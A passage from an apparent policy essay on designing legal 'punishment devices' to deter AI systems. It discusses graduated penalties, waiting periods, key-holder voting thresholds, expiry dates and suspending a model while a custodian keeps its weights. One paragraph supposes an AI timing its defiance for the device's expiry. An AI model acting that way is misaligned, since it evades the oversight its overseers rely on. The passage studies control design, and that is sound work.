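Builders of a punishment device could combine several features that make mistakes less harmful without making leniency too easy.

**Graduated penalties.** A mild penalty does less damage if it is a mistake, but officials may use it when they should impose a severe one. Baliga and colleagues find that adding a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence for this reason. Suppose an AI loses 10 from a month's suspension and 1 from a day's. If officials impose the month after 60 percent of offences, the AI expects to lose 6. Given the milder option, they might impose the month after only 30 percent of offences and the day after another 60 percent. They would punish more often, but the AI would expect to lose only 3.6. The law should therefore tie each penalty to the seriousness of the offence and not let officials choose the lighter one when they are unsure.

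A waiting period gives people time to find mistakes. If reviewers catch half of the remaining false alarms each day, only one in eight will remain to trigger punishment after three days. In the earlier example, this would raise the tolerable rate of false alarms from 2 percent to 16 percent, as long as the delay did not weaken deterrence. People would have to isolate the AI during those days, and the punishment should go ahead unless they find evidence that the alarm was false.

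Suppose five officials are key-holders who vote independently on whether to stop a punishment. Each has a 95 percent chance of voting to stop a false alarm and a 30 percent chance of voting to stop a deserved punishment.

| Who must agree to stop the punishment? | False alarms stopped | Deserved punishments stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single official | 95 percent | 30 percent |
| Any one of five | Almost 100 percent | 83 percent |
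| Any four of five | 98 percent | 3 percent |
| All five | 77 percent | 0.2 percent |

Requiring four out of five officials to agree is better in both respects than relying on one. The advantage shrinks if the same false report or political pressure influences all of them. Mihov and Sibert recommend committees whose members serve overlapping terms. In their model, a lenient new member has a reason to build a reputation by acting strictly in ordinary times, but will still respond to a large shock.

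A device with a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake each year has about a 5 percent chance of doing so within five years and a 26 percent chance within 30, so an expiry date helps if people examine the device's record before renewing it. But an AI that knows the date might wait until then to defy anyone, and officials might punish the AI hastily while they still could, much as three governments had to act before snapback expired. Deciding on renewal a year or two early would reduce both problems.

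Lohmann borrows the German engineering term *Sollbruchstelle* for a part designed to break under stress to protect the rest of a machine. Congress improvised something similar in 2013 when it let the Federal Aviation Administration move money to end flight delays but left the other budget cuts in place. A shutdown law could include a simple procedure for restoring one essential service, so that pressure from its users would not end the whole penalty.

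**Suspension with the weights kept.** People can end a suspension if they discover a mistake, but they cannot restore a model after deleting every copy. A suspension may still be severe enough to deter, since the model's users may have moved to a newer one after a year. To keep the threat believable, the law could require evidence of a false alarm, rather than a change of heart, for early release. An independent custodian should hold the weights, because a developer that kept them could secretly run the model again. The custodian would also have to guard against theft, since anyone with a stolen copy could run the model.
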